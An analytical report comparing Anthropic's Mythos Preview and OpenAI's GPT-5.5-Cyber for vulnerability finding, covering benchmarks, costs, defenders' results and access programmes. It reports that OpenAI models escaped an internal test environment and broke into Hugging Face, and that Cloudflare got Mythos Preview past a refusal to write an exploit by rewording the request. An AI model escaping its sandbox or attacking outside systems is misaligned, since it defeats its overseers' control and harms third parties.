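XBOW, a security company, sells automated penetration tests, in which software attacks a customer's website to find weaknesses before criminals do. It had early access to both models (Ciccone, 2026, *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*). Epoch AI's index includes XBOW's results, so they are not a separate check on the index.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the main test. XBOW ran its agents against open-source web applications that it had frozen at versions with known flaws. The model had 80 actions, each a command or a short script, to find a flaw and prove it could exploit it. Unlike ExploitBench and ExploitGym, this test measures discovery as well as exploitation.

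Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was less pronounced, but became much clearer when Ziegler changed the chart to limit the models by the amount of text they produced instead of the number of actions, and to show odds instead of success rates.

There are good reasons for both changes. Counting actions can be unfair because one model may do in a single long script what another does in five short ones. Odds show how much rarer failures have become. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one that succeeds 95% has odds of 19 to 1. The second model misses half as many flaws, which matters to a customer who wants to find them all. But its odds are more than double the first model's, while its success rate is only five percentage points higher, so a reader could easily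 overestimate the difference.

Ziegler thought Mythos Preview was extremely good at auditing source code but less impressive at validating exploits. Epoch AI concluded almost the opposite, that the model's clearest advance was in writing exploits. The difference in targets may explain the disagreement. An attack on V8 requires a chain of capabilities, each used to gain a more powerful one. Lee and Brumley describe exploiting a web application as essentially a single step, which gives a model that excels at long chains less chance to stand out.

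XBOW may also have used an early checkpoint, because Anthropic invited it to test the model about two months before Ziegler's post of 12 May. That would be several weeks before the launch.

XBOW has a commercial interest in some of these conclusions. Ziegler argues that even a powerful model needs software to work safely on live websites, which is what XBOW sells, and he ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. XBOW also uses models from several companies, so it benefits if customers believe that no single model is best for everything. Neither interest gives it an obvious reason to favour either model. The bigger problem is that outsiders cannot check the comparison in detail, because Ziegler presented it mainly in charts and Epoch AI was unable to confirm anything further with the company.

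### When the weaker model is the better buy

Mythos Preview was no longer the best model on XBOW's benchmarks when Ziegler compared the models at the same estimated running cost, with Mythos Preview priced at five times as much as an Opus model. Another model could reach higher accuracy for less money if it had more time. Ziegler thought that letting GPT-5.5 work for as long as it needed was often better than paying for a short run with Mythos Preview.

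Suppose one model succeeds in 60% of attempts at $200 each, and another succeeds in 20% at $25 each. The first has the better score, but $200 also buys eight attempts with the second. If those attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The model with the lower score is then the better choice for anyone who can tolerate a few failures.

GPT-5.5 may have been cheaper to use than Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. It cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures, or about $260 for each success. Wang and colleagues did not publish a cost for Mythos Preview, but it can be roughly estimated from Opus 4.6, which cost $21.76 per task and used almost the same number of model calls. If each call involved a similar amount of text, Mythos Preview, at five times the price of Opus 4.6, would have cost about $110 per task, or about $630 for each success.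 GPT-5.5 could have attempted every task three times for the same money.

In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws on which it ran its own code. GPT-5.5 in Codex cost about $1,200 in total and succeeded on one flaw. The cost per exploited flaw was therefore similar, but spending $25,000 on GPT-5.5 would not necessarily have produced 18 exploits. If it had little or no chance of getting past the sandbox on most of the other flaws, more attempts would mostly have raised the cost without producing more exploits.

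The better choice therefore depends on the job. The cheaper model would probably be more useful to a company that wants to check thousands of websites for ordinary flaws, while an attacker who needs to break into one well-defended browser might have to pay for the stronger one.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, it described the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using only about a third as many output tokens.

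## What did defenders find when they used the models?

Defenders used both companies' models to find many previously unknown flaws in real software, some of them serious. But no defender published a test in which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber searched the same code on the same budget. The defenders' reports therefore show what the models could do in practice, but give little evidence of which was better at finding flaws.

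### What Anthropic's partners reported

Four early users of Mythos Preview published their own accounts. The most detailed is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Palo Alto Networks used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of web applications, described the model's strengths without giving a count of its findings, as did Amazon Web Services (AWS) in *Building AI defenses at scale*.

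| Organisation | Searched | Flaws found | Severity | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Firefox | 271 | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low | no rate given |
| Palo Alto Networks | over 130 products | 75 | no breakdown | about 30% |
| Cloudflare | over 50 code repositories | no count | no breakdown | fewer than with earlier models |
| AWS | critical codebases | no count | no breakdown | no rate given |

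The severity of the Firefox flaws was unclear at first. Mozilla's advisory credited Claude with only three CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), so SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 bugs were probably minor. Mozilla later explained that those three CVEs came from earlier work by Anthropic, and that it had grouped the 271 bugs with other internal finds under three further CVEs. It rated two-thirds of the 271 "high", meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

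Mozilla usually rates a memory flaw by the kind of crash it causes and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort, so it can give a flaw a high rating without having a working attack. Most attacks on Firefox also need several flaws, because the browser runs web pages inside a sandbox. Some of the flaws Mozilla described would let an attacker escape the sandbox, but only after another flaw had given them control inside it.

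Several of the bugs were old. One had been for 15 years in the code that handles labels on web forms, and another had been for 20 years in a feature for transforming documents. A third appeared when a table had more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed inputs to make it fail, had missed it for years. But Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Palo Alto Networks likewise wrote that the models had found new attacks but no new attack techniques.

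Palo Alto Networks published 26 CVEs in May, covering 75 issues, none of which attackers were known to be exploiting. Axios called the 75 issues more than seven times the usual number, which it put at five to ten a month. The company's post says it usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month, so 26 is more than five times the norm. The security blog flyingpenguin argues that the company's advisory feed contradicts the company's account in at least three ways.

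Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare were both impressed by how well the models combined flaws. In several cases at Palo Alto Networks, the models combined flaws too minor to disclose individually into a serious one. Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same scaffold as Mythos Preview and found that they caught a fair number of the same bugs. But these models tended to stop after describing a bug well, whereas Mythos Preview went on to build a working attack. This fits the exploit-writing benchmarks, where Mythos Preview's lead was clearest.

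AWS reported that Mythos Preview was more productive than its predecessors and needed less guidance from engineers, even on code that AI tools already reviewed continuously. AWS had a commercial reason to praise the model, because it is Anthropic's main cloud provider and offered Mythos Preview to selected customers.

### False alarms

A tool that reports many flaws can make security worse if most of the reports are wrong, because people have to check them. Palo Alto Networks had a false-positive rate of about 30%, though it varied widely with the information its researchers gave the models. If that means three in ten reports were wrong, the models reported about 32 false flaws along with the 75 real ones.

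Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview's reports contained fewer vague warnings and clearer steps for reproducing a bug. It credited much of this to the model's ability to prove that a suspected bug was real. The model wrote code to trigger the bug, ran it, and revised its hypothesis if nothing happened. Mozilla's scaffold worked similarly and let other models test suspected bugs too.

The scaffold mattered a great deal. Cloudflare typically ran about fifty AI agents at once, each looking for one type of attack in one part of the code. A separate agent then tried to disprove each finding, and others checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. People still had to be careful with the results. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

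Mythos Preview also refused some of Cloudflare's requests, although Cloudflare's version lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models. In one case, the model confirmed several serious memory bugs but declined to write a demonstration exploit. It gave a different answer when Cloudflare reworded the request. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less often, which could make it more useful for such work even if it was no more capable.

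### The curl case

The best-known sceptical report came from the curl project. Curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Instead, someone who already had the model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the results on 6 May. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes how curl's security team dealt with them.

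The AI-written report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three others were false positives that described shortcomings already in curl's documentation, and the team classed the last as an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four rejected findings as false positives. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and nearly all of those were real.

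Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools had. Those tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

But Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had already removed many of the simple bugs, and that Mythos might do better on other software. A fair comparison would have required running the older tools again on the same version of curl. His verdict was also narrower than some readers assumed, because he thought AI tools in general were far better than traditional code analysers.

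By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the October release alone fixed 22, including only the third high-severity flaw since 2021. Some of these flaws may have been in code written after May, but probably not all of them were, so the short list in May probably reflected the limits of one scan as well as the quality of curl's code.

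The same thing happened on a smaller scale in August. Stenberg reported that neither Mythos nor Codex Security could find anything more in curl. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that within days AISLE, a company that sells AI security scanning, had sent in 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs. Fort works for AISLE, but curl's maintainers judged the reports. The tie at zero between Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools shows only that both had missed something.

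In November, Anthropic's automated scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the curl team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. Anthropic does not seem to say which model the service uses, and curl had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, and the most common error was reporting an ordinary bug as a vulnerability.

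### A better model or more searching?

One codebase is weak evidence about software in general, so Epoch AI counted the publicly recorded CVEs rated high or critical for 21 notable organisations and compared them with the 2025 baseline. The count was 142% above the baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to rise further because vulnerabilities are catalogued some time after they are discovered.

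The timing suggests that Mythos Preview helped cause the increase, but organisations were also spending much more on searching for flaws. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models. The CVE count alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed. A company that normally finds ten serious flaws a month could find 36 by using the same tools on 3.6 times as much code, or by spending 1.8 times as much on a model that finds twice as many flaws per dollar.

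Mozilla's figures also don't isolate the effect of the model. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271, about twelve times as many. But Mozilla had built its own scaffold in the meantime, and even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of new flaws with it. Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them.

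Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, it attributes about 37 to Mythos Preview and about 37 to other AI models. Mythos Preview's much larger total doesn't prove that it is better at finding bugs, because Mozilla doesn't say how long each model searched or whether the others worked on code that Mythos Preview had already covered.

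CVE counts also depend on how organisations group flaws. Mozilla put 316 bugs, including the 271, under three CVEs, while Palo Alto Networks used 26 CVEs for its 75 issues. Epoch AI's count could therefore miss most of the increase at Mozilla.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a much larger total of more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, found by the project's first partners, about 50 organisations, by early June. This total is limited as evidence about the model in the same way, because Anthropic does not compare it with what the partners would have found by spending as much on an older model. Curl's experience also shows how much severity ratings can fall when a program's maintainers review them.

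Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. It thought Mythos Preview improved on them mainly by producing fewer false positives and judging severity better. Cloudflare's account supports the claim about false positives, but the curl report is a counterexample to the claim about severity.

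### Could small models have found the same flaws?

AISLE argued that cheap models could already do much of the analysis needed to find software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small or inexpensive models, most of them free to download. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old buffer overflow in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers.

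A 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD, was harder. It depends on what happens when very large numbers overflow, and only one of the eight models identified the whole problem. Another model, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

Critics replied that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by picking out the faulty function and telling them that it handled data from the network. A model searching an entire operating system has to decide which of many thousands of functions deserve attention. Fort had acknowledged this limit and argued that a good scaffold could narrow the search.

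A reader then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both the flawed and repaired versions.

False alarms like these matter much more when a model searches a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are flawed. A model that catches all ten but flags 5% of the sound functions will produce about 500 false alarms. Fort's models would probably do better on ordinary code than on a function whose flaw had just been fixed, but even a low error rate creates a lot of work.

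AISLE answered the first objection in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, by building a simple scanner that searched whole codebases without being told where to look. The scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw with small models, and also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is better evidence for AISLE's claim than the first study, though AISLE sells scanning systems and benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

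Fort's results do less to challenge Mythos Preview's reputation for writing exploits. The FreeBSD attack had to fit into a small space, so Mythos Preview split it across 15 network requests. None of the small models suggested this. Several suggested other solutions, but Fort did not test them.

### What users of OpenAI's models reported

In its announcement of 7 May, OpenAI quoted several companies, including Cisco and Snyk, but they praised GPT-5.5 in general terms and gave no figures.

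On 22 June, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced a project to help the maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had flagged hundreds of possible security issues in the Linux kernel. For 24 of them, the model produced exploits that let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine. For another eight, it showed how to leak information about the kernel's memory.

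OpenAI also listed 34 confirmed vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, more than ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser and five in V8, but it didn't say which of its models found them. GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox during safety testing. Mozilla fixed it two days before a hacking competition in Berlin, and OpenAI says the fix led five of the six teams planning to attack Firefox to withdraw.

OpenAI had still not published the full technical account it promised in May. It withheld its exploit details while developers prepared fixes, and promised deeper reports later. In its other announcement that day, the company said it was still evaluating the model on complex real codebases.

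The most useful independent detail comes from Trail of Bits, a security company that OpenAI funded to work on the project. In the first week, its engineers worked on 19 open-source projects, including curl. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes, 37 of which the projects had already accepted. These numbers can't be compared with Mozilla's 271 because many of the changes were new tests, features or other improvements. The company gave no separate result for curl.

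GPT-5.5-Cyber did especially well on zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. The engineers asked it to find bugs that an attacker could exploit remotely, but did not tell it how. The model built a set of fuzzing tools rather than read the code, on the grounds that reading such a heavily reviewed library would waste tokens. It finished in under a day, and Trail of Bits estimated the same work would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks. The company later published a separate account, *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026).

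Trail of Bits also had trouble with false positives and exaggerated severity. Without guidance, the models tended to rate everything as critical. Documentation explaining what a project did and did not consider a security problem helped a lot. The curl project had a similar experience with Anthropic's tools, so the tendency does not seem specific to one company's models.

Maintainers quoted by Trail of Bits were enthusiastic about the reports they received. One said that the project had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, despite a security audit the year before and countless AI scans by other people. But Trail of Bits chose the quotations, and its engineers had checked every security finding before a maintainer saw it, so the praise is for the engineers and the model together. Stenberg's team, by contrast, received an AI-written report and had to check it itself.

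It is also unclear whether Trail of Bits used the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber or the stronger version that OpenAI released on 22 June. Trail of Bits has since reported more than 2,000 issues in total, but its engineers have also used later models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the larger discoveries OpenAI announced in August, including more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel, came from the next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

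Less has been published about what defenders found with GPT-5.5-Cyber than with Mythos Preview. The public results for GPT-5.5-Cyber include impressive individual finds, but no breakdown by severity like Mozilla's and no false-positive rate for the model alone, so we can't tell whether it found fewer serious flaws than Mythos Preview or just had fewer users who published their results.

Palo Alto Networks is the exception because it used both models. Its chief product officer, Lee Klarich, told Axios that the two developers' models were similarly powerful but tended to find different types of vulnerability. His account is better evidence of parity than that of the unnamed source Axios had quoted six days earlier, because he spoke openly for a customer that had tried both. However, the company was a partner of both developers and had little reason to offend either.

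The company may also have used the models for very different lengths of time. It began testing Mythos Preview on 7 April, while GPT-5.5-Cyber's limited preview opened six days before the company published its results. It may have had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber before then.

Palo Alto Networks says the models found different flaws because of their training, and recommends using several models to find as many flaws as possible. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since Cloudflare found that the same request to Mythos Preview could produce different outcomes. Running each model twice on the same code would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

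## How did OpenAI and Anthropic compete for defenders?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, while OpenAI set out to give thousands of verified defenders a version of its best general model that refused fewer requests. The two developers competed to reach more defenders, sign up governments and get their models into security products. They did not have to compete for several of the biggest security companies, which joined both programmes.

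OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) on 5 February, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, so the programme can't have been a reaction to Glasswing. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.4. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described the new model as apparently OpenAI's answer to Mythos, and admitted to having missed the February launch. OpenAI said it was preparing for stronger models of its own, but it may have timed the expansion in response to Glasswing.

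### What each company offered

Anthropic set out Glasswing's terms on 7 April, and OpenAI described its levels of access on 7 May.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, or GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Who could join | organisations that Anthropic selected; open-source maintainers could apply | individuals and organisations that OpenAI verified; for GPT-5.5-Cyber, only defenders of critical infrastructure |
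| Size | about 50 organisations | thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's April plan |
| Credits | up to $100 million | $10 million |
| Price after credits | $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens | no price in the GPT-5.5-Cyber announcement |
| Main permitted work | finding flaws, testing compiled programs, securing devices, penetration testing | code review, malware analysis, checking patches; penetration testing with GPT-5.5-Cyber |
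| Other support | shared lessons between partners, $4 million in donations to open-source groups | a code scanner, Codex Security, for selected open-source projects |

Anthropic's figures imply that at least 52 outside organisations had access to Mythos Preview, though press reports often say about 40. The company named twelve launch partners, counting itself. Seven were other technology companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and two were security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The last two were the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to "over 40 additional organizations". In June it rounded the total to "roughly 50". Axios counted around 40 including the twelve partners, so it seems to have mistaken the number of additional organisations for the total.

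OpenAI's numbers are less precise. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI gave "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams as the scale it was working towards, not as a count of approved users. It did not say how many defenders received GPT-5.5-Cyber.

To join, individuals sent a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in systems were protected against it.

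Anthropic's $100 million in credits paid for Glasswing members and other participants to use Mythos Preview. If 50 organisations shared the credits equally, each would get $2 million, enough for roughly 10,000 attempts at exploiting a browser flaw at Mythos Preview's average ExploitBench cost of about $200 per attempt. OpenAI's $10 million in credits was for teams that secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first recipients as Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, all specialist security companies.

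OpenAI and Anthropic each had a broad programme and a narrow one. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on its public models for approved security professionals, beginning with Claude Opus 4.7. The companies differed mainly in how capable a model most defenders could get. GPT-5.5 was about as capable as GPT-5.5-Cyber, whereas Opus 4.7 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview. A small security team that Anthropic had not selected could therefore get a model much closer to the best available hacking ability from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

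### The companies that joined both programmes

On 16 April OpenAI named 17 organisations that had signed up to Trusted Access for Cyber. Five of them were also among Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Cloudflare, which was on OpenAI's list, also used Mythos Preview.

Neither company announced a condition against using the other's models. Security companies had good reason to use both, since Palo Alto Networks found that different models tended to catch different flaws. These companies also sell to customers who may prefer one developer or the other.

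Amazon helped sell both companies' models. It was a Glasswing launch partner and offered Mythos Preview through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. By late 2026, Bedrock customers could also use OpenAI's security models.

These lists don't show how much each company used each model. OpenAI also didn't say which of its 17 organisations later received GPT-5.5-Cyber, so some may have compared Mythos Preview only with the more restricted GPT-5.5. Still, given the overlap, large defenders probably didn't see the programmes as alternatives. The choice mattered more to smaller organisations, most of which could not get Mythos Preview.

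### From internal use to security products

In May, OpenAI grouped its security offerings under the name Daybreak. According to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*, the platform combined the company's models with Codex to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes. It had the three levels of access OpenAI had already announced, so the launch changed little for previously approved defenders.

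On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and many of them maintained code that other organisations relied on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

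Twenty days later, OpenAI opened Daybreak to security vendors. Those in the new partner programme could use GPT-5.5, with its reduced refusals, in the products and services they sold (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). OpenAI displayed the logos of 28 partners, including IBM, Fortinet and Wiz. The partners' customers benefited from the model's work but could not use the model directly.

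This was a way to reach organisations that would never apply for access themselves. A small bank may have nobody who knows how to run a security audit with an AI model, but it probably already pays for security software.

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits, did something similar for open-source software by paying security researchers to check the models' findings. More than 30 projects signed up, including the programming languages Python and Go. OpenAI also gave the projects ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, credits and conditional access to Codex Security. To show why maintainers needed people as well as software, OpenAI cited a Linux Foundation and Harvard study. In 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

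Anthropic moved towards security products in August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when someone can instruct a model directly. A customer who receives only a list of suggested patches cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic therefore began working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their products. It also let businesses on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with the model through Claude Security, and set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects.

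By then OpenAI had also let approved partners use its more permissive, specialised cyber models in products, managed services and work for customers. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists projects by three of Glasswing's launch partners. Cisco is trying the models in scanners that check add-ons for AI agents. CrowdStrike uses them to assess risks in cloud systems, and Palo Alto Networks uses them to test whether attackers could exploit weaknesses it has found.

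OpenAI made the largest financial offer on 3 September. It committed $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) to subsidised access, training and technical help for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. That is ten times Anthropic's original $100 million, but the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*. Both companies' credits presumably cost them less to provide than the listed price. OpenAI wants defenders to use the credit within six months, which may be difficult for organisations whose main problem is a lack of staff.

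### Governments and regions

OpenAI approached governments early and widely. In April it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and AISI, which test AI models for the US and British governments. According to Axios, by early May OpenAI was helping US federal agencies, state and local governments and American allies sign up for its more permissive models.

Anthropic was also talking to the US government. Greg Barbaccia, the federal government's chief information officer, told CyberScoop in April that Mythos could strengthen federal defences, but that its performance in real conditions was very uncertain. Around the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had asked Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to give Mythos to more organisations.

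European institutions seem to have waited longer than American companies for Mythos Preview. All twelve named launch partners were American. The Financial Times reported in June that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), which suggests that neither had the model during Glasswing's first eight weeks. Other European organisations may have had it, since Anthropic's launch announcement left about 40 additional organisations unnamed, and Britain's AISI had tested an early version.

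The delay gave OpenAI an opening. In May, CyberScoop reported that the European Commission was discussing access to OpenAI's models. On 22 June, OpenAI announced it had formed partnerships over the previous month with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions including ENISA.

By then, Anthropic had caught up in many of these countries. A TechCrunch report, excerpted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, lists 14 countries with organisations in the June expansion, eight of them European. The list comes from the Financial Times, which cited a person familiar with the matter. It includes all six countries that OpenAI named, but OpenAI's list is of government partnerships, while this one shows only where participating organisations are based. ENISA seems to have gained access to both companies' models within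 a few weeks, so it didn't have to choose between them either.

The US government has since gained more influence over who can use Anthropic's models. It issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, but by October Anthropic was offering newer Mythos models to defenders. Anthropic now consults the government on every application for its most permissive level of access. OpenAI has discussed its plans with the White House and lets CAISI test its models before release, but says it reviews applications itself.

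Below the national level, OpenAI has focused on American states and utilities. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. In September it announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps defend thousands of public bodies, including hospitals, schools and water systems.

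### The case for broad access

OpenAI gave its fullest argument for broad access in April. It argued that the same request can come from a hospital's security team or a criminal, so the danger depends on the user as well as the model. A company that can verify who its users are and monitor how they use the model can therefore safely allow them more than it allows the public. OpenAI added that attackers were already experimenting with existing models, so defenders could not wait. It also did not think anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective checks that software could increasingly carry out.

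An identity check can confirm who someone is, but it can't show what they will do or rule out that a criminal will later steal their account. The risk of misuse grows with the number of users. If, for example, one approved account in a thousand ends up in the wrong hands, the chance of at least one such failure is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. Glasswing's organisations must have had far more than 50 users between them, so the real difference in risk was smaller than in this example.

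A permissive model can also cause harm without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, which no identity check could have prevented. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.5-Cyber, was not involved, but acknowledged that reduced safeguards increase the risks from both misuse and misaligned models. It considered wide access for defenders important enough to accept those risks.

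OpenAI limited the danger by keeping many restrictions in place, even for approved users. That reduced the harm a bad user could do, but it also made the offer less broad than it sounded. Many defenders still met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI published the results of an internal test made up of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or building a chain of exploits:

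| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

On these requests, verification barely helped defenders who lacked access to a specialised model, and even GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than two in five of them. The test provides little evidence about everyday defensive work, for which OpenAI recommended the general model. But some researchers do need the advanced techniques. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some of them felt at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails.

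### The case for a small first group

Anthropic argues that a few well-chosen organisations can protect a very large number of people, because when Apple or Google fixes a flaw in its operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic also wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to make releasing such a model safe. A filter has to block attackers without blocking defenders, who often ask for the same things. Giving the model to a small group first would let defenders fix the most important software while Anthropic worked on that problem, and before rivals released similar models.

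But updates from large vendors do not fix everything. A water utility may run old equipment with its own settings and software that no Glasswing member will examine. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the 200 organisations with access in June were at most 0.1% of them.

A private company's choice of defenders is also hard to check. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not identify the organisations it added in June. Three of the original partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Anthropic's models. There were good reasons to include them, because they also run some of the world's most important software, but outsiders could not tell how Anthropic had compared these companies with the organisations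 it left out.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates how restrictions on models can hinder defenders. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said the site's own responders could not use frontier models during the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Goller thought OpenAI's new access levels had solved that problem.

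Anthropic had a partial answer to the charge that it was leaving defenders behind. By June both companies agreed that the main difficulty had become fixing flaws rather than finding them. If thousands more people had scanned the same open-source libraries with Mythos Preview, they might mostly have sent more reports to overworked maintainers. This argument doesn't apply to organisations scanning their own code, which they can fix themselves.

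Organisations without access had other ways to protect themselves. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix, told CyberScoop that the damage from a breach depends on how far an intruder can move before anyone notices. A company can limit that movement without a frontier model. Aviatrix sells products for this purpose.

### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

The two approaches have since converged. In August OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into two levels, Blue and Red. On 6 October Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to Mythos models and began moving Glasswing's members into it. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's current rules.

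| Level | Who can apply | Intended work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | no exploit development |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations | penetration testing, exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations | attack tests on systems such as power grids | 25 users |
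| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | usual safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | advanced security tests, vulnerability research | separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic now offers much of what OpenAI argued for in April. An independent researcher can apply with an identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It aims to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks, but these are taking longer because of high demand. Both companies require separate approval before a security firm can use its access to serve customers.

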